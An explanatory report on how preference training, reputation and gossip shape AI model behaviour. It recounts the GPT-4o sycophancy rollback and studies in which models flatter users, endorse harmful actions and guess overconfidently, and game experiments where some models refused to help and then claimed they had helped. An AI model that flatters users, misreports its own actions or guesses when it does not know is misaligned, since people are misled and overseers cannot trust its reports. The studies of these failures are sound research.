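A model that has learned a norm won't necessarily follow it, but preference training might make it do so. If raters' approval can do for models what reputation does for people, this training should make models considerate and honest about what they don't know.

Suppose a user asks whether an airline will refund part of a bereavement fare after the trip. The model writes two answers. One says yes and explains how to apply. The other says that airlines differ and she should check before buying. A rater picks the one he prefers, and he and other raters do the same for thousands of questions.

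The developer uses these choices to train a second model, called a *reward model*, which gives every answer a score *r*. The scores have to predict which of two answers a rater would choose, usually through the Bradley–Terry formula:

P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(*r*(B) − *r*(A)))

If the two scores are equal, the formula gives each answer a 50 per cent chance of being preferred. A one-point lead gives the higher-scoring answer a 73 per cent chance, and a two-point lead gives it 88. Training adjusts the reward model to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. The formula uses only the difference between the scores, so it still favours the better of two bad answers.

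The language model then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and the developer adjusts the language model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. Nobody has to read these answers, so the developer can repeat this process on a huge scale. Developers usually add a penalty for moving far from the language model's earlier behaviour, because training on the score alone can produce strange answers that the reward model overrates.

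This last step can turn a slight preference into a strong tendency. Suppose raters choose a flattering answer over an equally accurate blunt one 55 per cent of the time, which corresponds to a lead of 0.2 points. In the standard version of the method, the ideal result multiplies the odds of the flattering answer by exp(0.2/*β*), where *β* is the strength of the penalty for drifting. If a model starts out giving each answer half the time, then with *β* = 1 it ends up giving the flattering one 55 per cent of the time, which matches the raters' choices. With *β* = 0.1, it gives the flattering one 88 per cent of the time.

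### What the rater never finds out

In one respect, preference training works better than reputation. A developer can change a model's weights as soon as raters mark its answers down, whereas the colleague who gave bad advice about the refund may carry on as before despite the office's displeasure.

The rest of the chain is weak. A rater sees a single exchange, usually doesn't know which model wrote it and won't meet that model again, so he has no chance to trust it less. He also rarely learns whether the advice was right. He isn't the one going to a funeral or applying for the refund, so a clear yes looks more helpful to him than advice to check. The traveller finds out weeks later, but the rater doesn't hear about it.

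Raters may favour the confident answer, as people did in Sah, Moore and MacCoun's experiments when they couldn't check an adviser's accuracy. Raters are also a known audience, and speakers tend to adopt the views of such an audience.

Reputation has some of the same faults, as the Weather Channel's exaggerated rain forecasts showed, but viewers could see whether it rained. If a friend praises your plan and it fails, you can trust her judgement less afterwards, whereas a rater seldom gets to revise his choice.

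### April 2025

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. Users reported that it praised almost any idea they had and even supported delusions and destructive plans, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025). OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) adds that the model validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

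OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, which measure things like whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The GPT-4o update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with fresher data and changes to memory. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The user ratings probably amplified the sycophancy, because users sometimes favour answers that agree with them.

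OpenAI called this an early assessment. Because several things changed at once, we can't tell from this case how much the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings contributed. If they did, part of the problem came from people who, unlike paid raters, had something at stake. These users knew ChatGPT by name, could come back to it, and would live with the consequences of following its advice. But a user can rate a response within seconds, before she has resigned from her job or sent the angry message. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first account, OpenAI attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight.

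The Decoder's *"Daddy", "Master", "Guru"* describes a similar pattern in Anthropic's analysis of 1.5 million conversations with its model Claude. In rare cases, a conversation undermined the user's ability to make decisions, and users at first rated these conversations positively.

OpenAI's checks before the launch missed the problem partly because they relied on users' approval, which had also helped train the model. In A/B tests, the small number of users given the new version seemed to like it. The model also did well on OpenAI's fixed sets of test questions, but none of the tests the company used to decide on a launch measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched it anyway, a decision it later called wrong.

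By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version of the model, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI then said it would add tests for sycophancy, give hands-on testers more influence, and let some users try new models early. It also committed to blocking a launch over bad behaviour even when A/B results look good.

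Reputation probably helped to fix this. Users complained in public about a product they could name, and OpenAI had 500 million weekly users to lose. But that risk fell on the company, not the model, and the flattery was crude enough for people to notice. Users seem to miss milder flattery. Stanford (2026) reports that people in a later study couldn't tell when a chatbot was being overly agreeable, perhaps because it used neutral, academic language and seldom told them outright that they were right.

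### Taking the user's side

That study covers *social sycophancy*, its term for excessively affirming a person's actions or self-image, whether or not the model agrees with what she says. If someone admits she did something wrong and a chatbot replies that she did what was right for her, the reply both contradicts and flatters her.

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested 11 models, including GPT-4o and versions of Claude, Gemini, Llama and DeepSeek. On 3,027 general requests for advice, people endorsed what the user had done or planned to do in 39 per cent of cases, and the models did so "48% more" often. The bar labels in the paper's chart are differences from the human figure, which suggests that the increase is 48 percentage points and that the models' rate was about 87 per cent. If the increase is relative,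 their rate was about 58 per cent.

The researchers also used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and readers vote on whether they were in the wrong. They chose only posts where readers had voted against the writer. The models took the writer's side in 51 per cent of cases. One user asked about hanging rubbish on a tree in a park that had no bins. According to The Decoder, the top human reply was that you are supposed to take your rubbish home. GPT-4o praised the user's intention to clean up and called the lack of bins unfortunate.

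The human comparison figure for these posts is zero because the researchers selected only posts with that verdict. Many individual readers may have disagreed with the vote, so the 51 per cent measures how often models contradict a majority, and the gap between a model and a typical person is probably smaller. Cheng and colleagues say their results hold when they use judgements from paid online workers instead. On a third set of 6,560 statements about harmful, deceptive or illegal actions, models endorsed the action 47 per cent of the time.

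Three experiments then tested how such replies affect people. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in a conflict where Reddit readers had blamed them, and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised what they had done. In the third, they discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a model over eight rounds. The table shows how much higher or lower the ratings were after sycophantic replies, on seven-point scales.

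| Experiment | Participants | Feeling in the right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, warm or neutral tone | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined conflict, reply labelled human or AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Real conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

Participants also wrote to the other person in the conflict. Of those who had received a critical reply, 75 per cent apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50 per cent of those who had received a sycophantic one. Sycophantic replies mentioned the other person's point of view less often, which may explain part of the effect.

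These are substantial changes after so little contact, but the experiments had no neutral reply for comparison, because participants tended to read attempts at neutrality as approval. The difference may therefore be partly due to the critical reply making people more willing to apologise, as well as the flattering reply making them less willing. In the live chats, nobody had established who was at fault, so some participants may have been right not to apologise. The study also measured only intentions and letters, and didn't check whether friendships suffered.

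Participants rated the sycophantic replies 9 to 15 per cent higher in quality and were 13 per cent more inclined to come back for advice. Some called the models that agreed with them objective. People who thought a reply came from an AI trusted it less than people who thought a human had written it, but the reply influenced both groups equally. In preference training, a rater who compared the two kinds of reply would probably choose the sycophantic one, and the reward model would learn to predict that choice.

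Meng (2026), in *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, a letter to *Science*, calls sycophancy a predictable by-product of training on user preferences, but raises questions about the method of Cheng and colleagues' study. In *Social calibration of sycophantic AI—Response*, Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that their human judges were outsiders with no stake in the conflict. They say someone close to the user might answer differently because of "reputational accountability" and lasting consequences, but leave open whether that person would agree with the user more or less often. A friend has a reason to be frank because she has to live with the results of her advice, but frankness could also end the friendship. Without advice from friends for comparison, the study can't show that reputation produces franker advice than preference training does.

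### Sycophancy in newer models

Newer models have replaced many of those that Cheng and colleagues tested. Anthropic sampled a million conversations with Claude from March and April 2026 and picked out those in which people asked for personal guidance. An automatic classifier checked whether Claude was willing to push back, kept its position when challenged, and gave praise in proportion to merit. It found sycophancy in 9 per cent of the guidance conversations, but 25 per cent of those about relationships and 38 per cent of those about spirituality (quoted in Willison 2026).

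Anthropic was assessing its own model, and its 9 per cent isn't comparable with Cheng's 51 per cent, because most people who ask for guidance haven't just been judged in the wrong by a vote. A comparison between two Anthropic models is more informative. After the company added training data on relationship guidance, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about relationships half as often as Opus 4.6 and improved in other areas too, so further training can evidently reduce sycophancy.

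Sycophancy is still difficult to measure. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) gave the same prompts to ChatGPT-5.3, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Flash through their chat pages and their APIs. Sycophancy differed between the two, so a test of one may not describe what people get from the other. The study used a November 2024 version of GPT-4o as the judge, which is a slight concern because an update to that model was rolled back for sycophancy the following April.

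*The Granularity Gap* (2026) found low average sycophancy across several generations of Gemini. Answers rated more sycophantic tended to be rated less truthful, with a correlation of 0.40, but the same judge gave both scores at once and rated 94 per cent of answers as fully truthful. The correlation may therefore be due as much to how the judge scored the answers as to how Gemini behaved.

### Confidence without a penalty

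Pretraining, which involves no social feedback, seems to produce fairly well-calibrated probabilities. The model's penalty is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to what came next, so exaggerating its confidence raises its average penalty. For example, if one of two possible continuations is right 70 per cent of the time, a model that gives it a probability of 70 per cent has an average penalty of 0.61, and a model that gives it 90 per cent has an average penalty of 0.76.

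*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reprints OpenAI's charts of GPT-4's probabilities on multiple-choice questions. The probabilities matched how often the model was right before reinforcement learning, but matched less well afterwards. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) says that training on human feedback rewards confident answers whether or not they are correct. That may be right, but the charts compare GPT-4 before and after the whole process, so they can't separate the raters' influence from that of the other parts. They also show the probabilities the model gives to A, B, C or D, which can differ from the confidence it expresses in words.

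A model with calibrated probabilities can still make things up. Birthdays, for example, follow no pattern, so a model can't work out one person's birthday from other people's. Kalai and colleagues prove that, under idealised conditions, a calibrated model's rate of false answers should be at least roughly the share of facts that appear exactly once in its training text. If 20 per cent of birthdays appear once, the model should get at least about 20 per cent wrong. It could avoid these errors by saying "I don't know", and later training ought to teach it to do so. Kalai and colleagues accept that preference training has reduced some falsehoods, such as conspiracy theories.

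"Why Language Models Hallucinate" blames the remaining guesswork mostly on the tests that developers use to compare models. Of the ten popular tests it examined, nine gave a point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model that is only 10 per cent sure should still guess, since guessing can't lower its score. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost everything and got more than three-quarters wrong. Its accuracy was still slightly higher than that of GPT-5-mini, which made far fewer errors because it often declined to answer.

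Kalai and colleagues propose to give 1 point for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know", and a penalty of *t*/(1 − *t*) for a wrong answer, and to state this rule in the question. If the chance of being right is *p*, the expected score from answering is

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*),

which is above zero only when *p* is greater than *t*. With *t* = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3. (The 2025 version misprints it as 2.) Someone who is 80 per cent sure should answer, because she can expect 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points. Someone who is 70 per cent sure can expect 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2, so she should say that she doesn't know.

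*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) applied such rules to four leading models and tested a simple safeguard, in which a model answers twice and declines if its answers disagree. The table shows average SimpleQA scores without and with the safeguard, first for plain accuracy and then under a stated rule equivalent to a penalty of 1.

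| Model | Accuracy | Accuracy with safeguard | Penalty of 1 | Penalty of 1 with safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

A developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the safeguard for all four models, but one who used the penalty would adopt it. With penalties of 3 and 9, every model scored below zero without the safeguard, so always answering "I don't know" would have scored higher. A negative score with a penalty of 3 means that fewer than three-quarters of a model's answers were right, although it had been instructed to answer only when it was more than 75 per cent likely to be right. Newer models have replaced all four, but these results are better evidence of overconfidence than the old GPT-4 charts because they are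 based on what the models told the user.

The experiment shows which safeguards a test would favour, but not how much tests shape training or whether new scoring rules would produce better models. Three of the four researchers worked at OpenAI when they wrote the 2025 paper, so they should know how a developer chooses models, though they also have some reason to blame tests that the whole field uses.

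Kalai and colleagues note that people learn the value of admitting uncertainty outside school, "in the school of hard knocks". Their remedy is to penalize wrong answers, which doesn't require embarrassment or anyone who remembers the error. If it works, a model can learn when to admit ignorance from a penalty that isn't social. Social life does help set the size of the penalty, since a wrong answer about a film's starting time annoys a friend and a wrong answer about a drug dose may end the friendship. Kalai and colleagues consider it impractical to match penalties to real harm in this way, and they admit that users rarely say how sure they want a model to be.

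### Rewarding honest confidence

Other researchers put the cost of exaggeration directly into training. In *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a model gives an answer and a confidence *p* between 0 and 1. Its reward is

*v* − (*p* − *v*)²,

where *v* is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The first term rewards being right. The second subtracts half the Brier score that Chang and colleagues used for their forecasters, so a model does best on average by stating its real chance of being right.

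The researchers derive this kind of reward by averaging the rule "answer only if you are more than *t* sure" over many values of *t*. The model therefore doesn't need to know in advance how cautious a user is. Someone looking up a drug dose could ignore any answer with a confidence below 99 per cent, while someone settling a bet might accept 60 per cent.

This depends on being able to mark the answer right or wrong, which is easy for a birthday or a sum. Advice on whether a man should apologise to his sister can't be marked that way, so developers still have to rely on somebody's opinion of it. The same is true of questions about relationships and spirituality in general, where Anthropic found the most sycophancy.

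## Language models in games of reputation, trust and status

Experimenters can have language models play games for points to test whether the models follow a norm when breaking it would earn them more. In the donation game, an agent gives up points to help another and can recover them only if its reputation leads others to help it.

In *Cultural evolution of cooperation among LLM agents*, Vallinder and Hughes (2024) had language models play games of this kind with central access to information about each other's conduct. Zhu and colleagues object that those games had a known last round. A good reputation is no use after the last round, so a self-interested donor refuses to help in it. Everyone can foresee this, so self-interested donors have no reason to help in the round before either, and the same reasoning extends back to the first round. Models that cooperate anyway may just be generous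 by habit.

In Zhu's main version, the game has no last round. Zhu and colleagues instruct each agent to maximise its own long-term payoff, and no two agents meet twice. Only the donor and recipient know what the donor did. The recipient then posts a public message about it in one of five tones, which include praise, neutral comment and criticism. Before each decision, an agent reads these messages and a record of its own earlier rounds. The table shows how often donors helped, averaged over five repetitions. The last four models are what Zhu and colleagues call reasoning models, which generally work through a problem in text before answering.

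| Model | Without gossip | With gossip |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 36% | 99% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 (chat mode) | 0% | 94% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 94% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 8% | 60% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 (reasoning mode) | 0% | 100% |
| o4-mini | 0% | 98% |
| Kimi K2 | 0% | 73% |
| Qwen3-235B | 0% | 69% |

Gossip made a large difference to every model, though the three lowest figures in the last column varied a lot between repetitions. Zhu and colleagues conclude that reasoning models follow incentives more closely than chat models. The two groups cooperated about equally with gossip, at 87 per cent for the chat models and 85 for the reasoning models, but they differed more when cooperation wasn't in their interest. In games with a known last round, the reasoning models mostly refused to help even with gossip, while some chat models kept helping. The reasoning models also helped less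 when the instructions gave future payoffs less weight. They resemble the students who paid into a common pool only while their reputation was useful to them.

The agents were also fairly hard to fool. The researchers added two agents that never helped but praised each other and falsely criticised everyone else. Most models still earned more than these liars, because they compared the gossip with their own experience. When donors could report on themselves, the stronger reasoning models were mostly cooperative and honest. Some weaker models refused to help and then claimed to have helped, much as five-year-olds exaggerated how many stickers they had given.

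Written messages seem to help the models cooperate. Cooperation fell sharply when recipients could post only a 1 or a 0 with no agreed meaning, and several models still did worse than with full messages after the researchers specified that 1 was good. A full message can explain both what the donor did and what the recipient considers good behaviour.

The instructions described an endless game, but each agent made only four decisions as a donor. The experiment shows that models can work out what a good reputation would be worth if the game continued.

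### How models judge a refusal

Gossip helps only if the agents who spread it judge one another sensibly. In *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation*, Pires, Samson and colleagues (2025) gave 21 models 43,200 short scenes in which a donor helps a recipient or refuses to. The prompt stated whether the model already considered the recipient good or bad, and the model had to call the donor good or bad.

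With one exception, the models agreed that helping a good person is good and refusing is bad. Most also approved of helping a bad person, but they differed on whether refusing was acceptable too. Their judgements therefore fell between image scoring and simple standing, which excuses refusing to help a bad person. Within most families, larger and later models came closer to simple standing. Only Llama 3.3 70B came close to stern judging, which also condemns anyone who helps a bad person.

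Pires and colleagues then simulated populations of 100 players who adopted a model's verdicts. When everyone shared the same opinion of each player, rules close to stern judging produced cooperation about 96 per cent of the time, compared with 75 per cent for simple standing and 51 per cent for image scoring. When players held private opinions, Llama 3.3 70B's rule produced almost no cooperation. Hilbe's simulations had found the same weakness in stern judging. Claude 3.5 Haiku's rule was close to image scoring and produced moderate cooperation whether opinions were shared or private.

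The researchers also asked four of the models to judge in whatever way would maximise cooperation. All four moved towards image scoring, which is a reasonable choice when opinions are private but a poor one when everyone shares them. The models evidently didn't consider how reputations spread, even though they knew the goal.

The models had nothing at stake in these verdicts, so the verdicts are better evidence of social knowledge than of willingness to act on it. Irrelevant details also affected the verdicts, as nearly all the models judged donors somewhat differently depending on the gender and cultural background that the names suggested. Newer models have since replaced most of those tested, and real people wouldn't all defer to the same chatbot.

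### Responding to a partner's reputation

De Melo, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation*, tested whether models treat a partner differently because of the partner's reputation, whereas Zhu's agents had their own reputations to protect. Each model played 20 rounds of a prisoner's dilemma. If both players cooperate, each gets 5 points, and if both defect, each gets 3. If only one defects, the defector gets 7 and the other player gets 2. Defecting therefore earns more points in any single round, but two players who always cooperate score higher than two who always defect.

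Before the game, the model was told that its partner was cooperative, competitive, or unknown. The partner then followed either a generous or an exploitative script. After each round, the model was shown a picture of the partner's face, which might show joy after both had cooperated or after the partner had taken advantage of the model.

Three older models (Claude 3.5, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o) responded to the partner's behaviour, reputation and facial expressions. Three newer reasoning models (Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2) relied mainly on the partner's behaviour, cooperating in 91 per cent of rounds with generous partners and 18 per cent with exploitative ones. They also cooperated more often when the partner's reputation was good (62 per cent of rounds) than when it was bad (42 per cent). Facial expressions made no overall difference to the newer models, although Gemini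 3 responded to them slightly.

By a standard measure of effect size, reputation seems to have influenced the older models much more (0.14 to 0.66) than it influenced people in an earlier study with the same design (0.02). But this measure compares an effect with the unexplained variation, and repeated runs of one model vary much less than different people do. Even a modest response to reputation can therefore look very large in a model.

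To check whether the models understood the payoffs, de Melo and colleagues changed the game so that cooperating earned more points whatever the partner did. The older models cooperated only about 60 per cent of the time. In one case, GPT-4o's explanation was that defecting was safer because the partner had a competitive reputation, although defecting could only lose it points. The newer models cooperated every time.

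The newer models also differed in the last round, when the partner could no longer reward or punish them. Against a generous partner, GPT-5.2 always defected and Claude Sonnet 4.6 always cooperated. Gemini 3 always cooperated if the partner had a good reputation, but not always if the reputation was bad. Claude's cooperation in the last round is the clearest case in these experiments of a model giving up points to treat a partner fairly, though a habit of returning cooperation would produce the same move.

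Something other than reasoning may make the newer models better, because they also differ from the older ones in size, data and preference training. Having to explain a choice can also change it, in models as well as in people, and the researchers asked the newer models to explain every decision but did not ask this of the older ones in the main runs.

### Senior experts and junior trainees

Status can influence people even when nobody's payoff depends on it. In a 1972 experiment by the sociologist Joseph Berger and colleagues, pairs of enlisted airmen judged whether patterns contained more black or more white. Those who believed their partner was an officer deferred to him more often, although rank was irrelevant to the task.

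*Status Hierarchies in Language Models* (Barkett, 2026), a master's thesis at Columbia University, adapted this experiment. Two models each rated how positive a film review was, from 0 to 1. Each then read a description of its partner, saw both ratings and could revise its own. Barkett counted how often a model moved towards its partner's rating, in about 500 trials per condition. The table shows the results for two copies of GPT-4.1 nano, and for GPT-4.1 nano paired with the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo.

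| Pair and status | First model moved | Second model moved |
|---|---|---|
| Two copies, equal status | 43% | 44% |
| Two copies, first senior | 24% | 59% |
| GPT-4.1 nano and GPT-3.5, equal status | 76% | 78% |
| GPT-4.1 nano and GPT-3.5, first senior | 37% | 78% |
| GPT-4.1 nano and GPT-3.5, second senior | 77% | 74% |

Calling one copy a "senior expert and team leader" and the other a "junior trainee" clearly made a difference, but the instructions also specified whose judgement should take precedence. In a pilot study that described only the partners' credentials and expertise, the gap was about 6 percentage points and not statistically significant. Barkett concludes that models follow explicit instructions about authority but lack the human tendency to infer influence from indirect signs of status.

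That may be right, but the experiment didn't test it directly. Berger's airmen deferred to a rank that was irrelevant to the task, whereas every status description in Barkett's experiment was about skill at judging reviews. A model told that its partner was a colonel might still have deferred.

Barkett also argues that differences in capability matter more than status, because GPT-3.5 moved towards its partner's rating in about three-quarters of trials whatever its title. But with equal status, the stronger model moved almost as often. A simpler explanation is that two different models probably disagree more often than two copies of one model, and a model can't move towards a partner that gave the same rating.

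Neither prestige nor dominance quite describes what happened, because the senior copy hadn't earned anyone's respect and couldn't punish a junior that ignored it. Each pair completed only one trial, so neither partner had time to gain or lose standing.

Barkett admits that the models were almost certainly trained on accounts of Berger's experiment and others like it. They may have reproduced descriptions in their training data of how junior people behave.

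### Remembering an experiment or working out the payoffs

The same suspicion applies to any famous game. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) presents SILICA, a benchmark designed to separate memory from calculation. It compares models with published results from people, then changes the wording or the payoffs to see how the models respond. Bin Tareaf tested 12 openly available models in a total of 9,115 runs.

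In one game, four agents each receive 20 points in each of ten rounds and decide how much to contribute to a common pool. Every contributed point returns 0.4 points to each of the four, so the group gains but the contributor loses a net 0.6. People typically start by giving about half and end by giving about 15 per cent. Eight of the 11 models with enough data were close to the human figure in the first round, but none was close in the last. By then, seven models were giving more than at the start, three were giving the same amount and one was giving less.

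Even the match in the first round is weak evidence, because half is an obvious amount to give. Qwen3-14B gave exactly half in both the first and last rounds of every run, which doesn't suggest that its choices depended on the other players.

The models also responded badly to sanctions. In one version, an agent could spend a point to take three from another agent. This option usually raises contributions in human groups, but it lowered final contributions in four of the nine models that could be compared, by up to 53 per cent of the starting points. Contributions fell furthest in the models that spent most on punishment. Other agents observed the offender and treated it worse, but its later behaviour didn't improve.

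Wording could matter as much as incentives. When Bin Tareaf swapped the order in which the prompt listed the two actions in a prisoner's dilemma, Qwen3-14B's cooperation fell by 58 percentage points from 85 per cent. This was an extreme case. Changing only the format had a significant effect in 8 of 71 comparisons, while changing the content, such as by giving the agent a selfish personality, had a significant effect in 56 of 111.

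The most informative test uses the *ultimatum game*. A proposer offers a responder part of 100 points. If the responder accepts, they split the points as proposed; otherwise, neither gets anything. People often reject offers below about a third, although any offer is better than nothing. In the altered version, a responder that rejects an offer receives 40 points. An offer of 37 separates the two explanations, because a model that repeats the well-known human pattern accepts it, while one that works out the payoffs rejects it to get 40.

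The test hardly worked at first because each model played against itself and most never proposed an offer between 30 and 40. Bin Tareaf therefore gave every model the same nine offers, from 10 to 50. Only R1-Distill, the one model trained for reasoning, set its limit at the right place for the new payoffs, rejecting nearly all offers up to 37 and accepting those of 40 or more. Qwen3-32B rejected offers up to 30 but accepted 33 and 37, apparently using the human limit even though this lost it points. Qwen3-8B accepted everything, including offers of 10 when it could have had 40.

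This shows which models failed to use the payoffs, but not always why. Qwen3-32B might have memorised an experiment, or learned from ordinary text that people shouldn't accept less than a third. When Bin Tareaf asked models whether they recognised the games, their answers didn't predict how they played.

In another of SILICA's games, Bin Tareaf at first mistook an effect of the setup for memory. Agents met in pairs and tried to choose the same name from a list of ten, which every agent saw in the same order. Several models agreed immediately, which seemed to show that they were recalling a published experiment. When each agent got its own shuffled list, seven of eight models still always reached agreement, but most took about one and a half to two and a half times as long.

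SILICA reveals little about the most capable systems. All 12 models were small enough to run on a single consumer graphics card, and Bin Tareaf turned off the optional reasoning mode in the Qwen3 models. R1-Distill, a small model trained to imitate a larger one, completed only part of the benchmark. The human results also came mostly from university students in Western countries, so a model that doesn't match them might still resemble other groups of people.

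### The same game in different units

Commercial models can also be sensitive to the prompt, not just small open ones. In *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026) had five commercial models play 10,000 ten-round prisoner's dilemmas. They multiplied all the payoffs by the same number, which ranged from 0.01 to 1,000. The better choices remain better by the same proportion, so a player who cares only about the payoffs has no reason to play differently.

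All five models changed their behaviour. The table shows the lowest and highest average cooperation across the ten scales.

| Model | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37% | 45% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 44% | 68% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68% | 87% |
| Qwen3-235B | 40% | 49% |
| Grok 4.20 | 27% | 91% |

Grok mostly defected when the stakes were tiny and mostly cooperated when they were larger, while Qwen became slightly less cooperative as the stakes grew. Large stakes can also change people's behaviour, but usually only modestly, and people have a reason to care whether they could lose a penny or a month's pay.

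Han and colleagues also told each agent either "You are cooperative" or "You are selfish". At the two smallest scales, all five models cooperated *more* when told they were selfish. Qwen and Grok did so at every scale. The data don't show why, but the story in the prompt might be the reason. It described a criminal interrogation, where a cooperative suspect could be one who helps the police by betraying the other suspect. A model that betrayed the other suspect after being told "You are cooperative" could therefore have been following its instructions sensibly, even if it looked confused.

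### How far the results conflict

The hopeful and sceptical results conflict less than they seem to, because the studies measured different things. Zhu and colleagues tested whether models help more when gossip makes helping worthwhile. SILICA tests, among other things, whether models behave like people. A model that always helps once gossip makes it worthwhile can pass the first test and fail the second, since people are rarely so consistent. A model that never contributes to a pool because contributing loses points can also pass the first and fail the second.

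Where the studies overlap, their results mostly agree. SILICA and the study by de Melo and colleagues both include a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which cooperating always pays more. In SILICA, Qwen3-32B cooperated throughout the first nine rounds but defected in 32 per cent of last rounds, as if it had learned that players defect at the end. The newer models in de Melo's study never made this mistake, though GPT-5.2 did defect at the end of the ordinary game, where defecting pays. Together with R1-Distill's success in the ultimatum game, this suggests that newer reasoning models use the payoffs they are given much better than older or smaller models do.

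It is less clear whether they do so reliably. De Melo's check was small, with one run per model in each condition, and the study used a single cover story. Han's results show that some recent commercial models can change their behaviour a great deal when only the units change, although three of the five were small versions. o4-mini's 98 per cent cooperation with gossip is therefore best treated as a result from one description of one game. A good next step would be to run Zhu's game on the strongest current models with the actions reordered and the payoffs rescaled. If gossip still increased cooperation, it would be much harder to attribute the result to the prompt.

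### Points that nobody loses

The payoffs in all these games are numbers in a prompt. Swiss students who helped a stranger in the donation game went home with less money, but when o4-mini helps, it loses nothing it could have used after the game. Han and colleagues could make the highest stakes 100,000 times the lowest without having to pay them out.

An agent in Zhu's game therefore has a reputation only in a limited sense. All four links of a social consequence are present during the game, but their effect normally ends when the game does, just as the effect of a complaint to a chatbot ends with the conversation.

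The games show that some models can accept a lower score now for a higher one later when instructed to maximise the total. This is useful evidence of planning with other agents' opinions in mind, but much weaker evidence that a model would keep to a norm against its own interests, because the instructions supplied the goal and the model had nothing of its own at stake.

Whether an agent has anything to lose matters less to someone who lets it negotiate for her. If it behaves like GPT-5.2 and defects in what it takes to be the last round, her supplier may refuse to deal with her again, and she then loses money and her reputation.

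## Moltbook: AI agents with votes and karma

In those games, an agent's reputation disappeared when the game ended. On Moltbook, a social network that opened to AI agents in late January 2026, an agent keeps its name, its old posts and a public score called *karma*. Agents post and comment in topic-based communities and vote one another's contributions up or down, and these votes add up to an agent's karma. If ratings from others are enough to teach a language model how to behave, that learning should be visible on Moltbook.

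Matt Schlicht, the head of an AI shopping start-up, made Moltbook in a weekend by prompting an AI to write the code, according to Hindustan Times' *Meta Platforms to acquire AI social network Moltbook for Agentic AI chops*. Humans could watch but weren't supposed to post. Within days, agents seemed to have founded a religion and called for an end to humanity. Meta announced in March that it had agreed to buy the site. A Meta executive said existing users could keep access for now but that changes might follow, according to The Hans India's *Meta Acquires AI-Only Social Platform Moltbook to Boost Agentic AI Ambitions*. TechRadar's *Meta snaps up AI agent social network Moltbook* found the company's longer-term plans unclear.

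### How an agent takes part

Most of the agents use OpenClaw, a program that runs on the owner's computer and connects a language model such as Claude or Gemini to other software. The owner sets the agent up with text files. *When Agents Talk* (2026) lists the main ones as SOUL.md for the agent's personality and beliefs, HEARTBEAT.md for its routine, and MEMORY.md for what it carries over between sessions.

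*Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) explains that a timer brings the agent back to Moltbook by making it download a checklist from the site and work through it. The timer ran every few hours at first and every 30 minutes from 5 February. Each time, the agent looks at the feed, may comment or post, and then stops until the next run. The instructions also include general encouragement, such as "be the friend who shows up".

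### Do agents write more of what gets votes?

*Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026) tested whether votes change what agents write about. Suppose an agent publishes ten posts. The three with the highest scores are about debugging, and the three with the lowest are poems. A program turns each post into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, so that posts on similar subjects are close together. The researchers can then measure how far the agent's average post is from the debugging posts and from the poems.

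The agent then writes ten more posts. If the distance to the debugging posts falls from 0.30 to 0.22 and the distance to the poems rises from 0.30 to 0.37, the agent has moved 0.08 towards its successes and 0.07 away from its failures, or 0.15 in total.

But the agent might have been moving away from poetry anyway. The researchers therefore shuffled the scores among the first ten posts at random and repeated the calculation. If votes mattered, the real scores should have produced more movement than the shuffled ones, but they didn't. The real totals centred on zero and had almost the same spread as the shuffled ones. Comparing word sequences instead of meanings gave the same result.

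Commenting on another agent's post had no visible effect on an agent's own posts either. Li and colleagues found that the 20 posts an agent wrote after a comment were no more similar to the post it had commented on than the 20 it wrote before. No lasting leaders appeared, and the most influential agents changed from day to day. The researchers also published 45 posts asking agents to recommend influential users or notable posts. Only 15 got any comments, and only one got recommendations of accounts or posts that existed.

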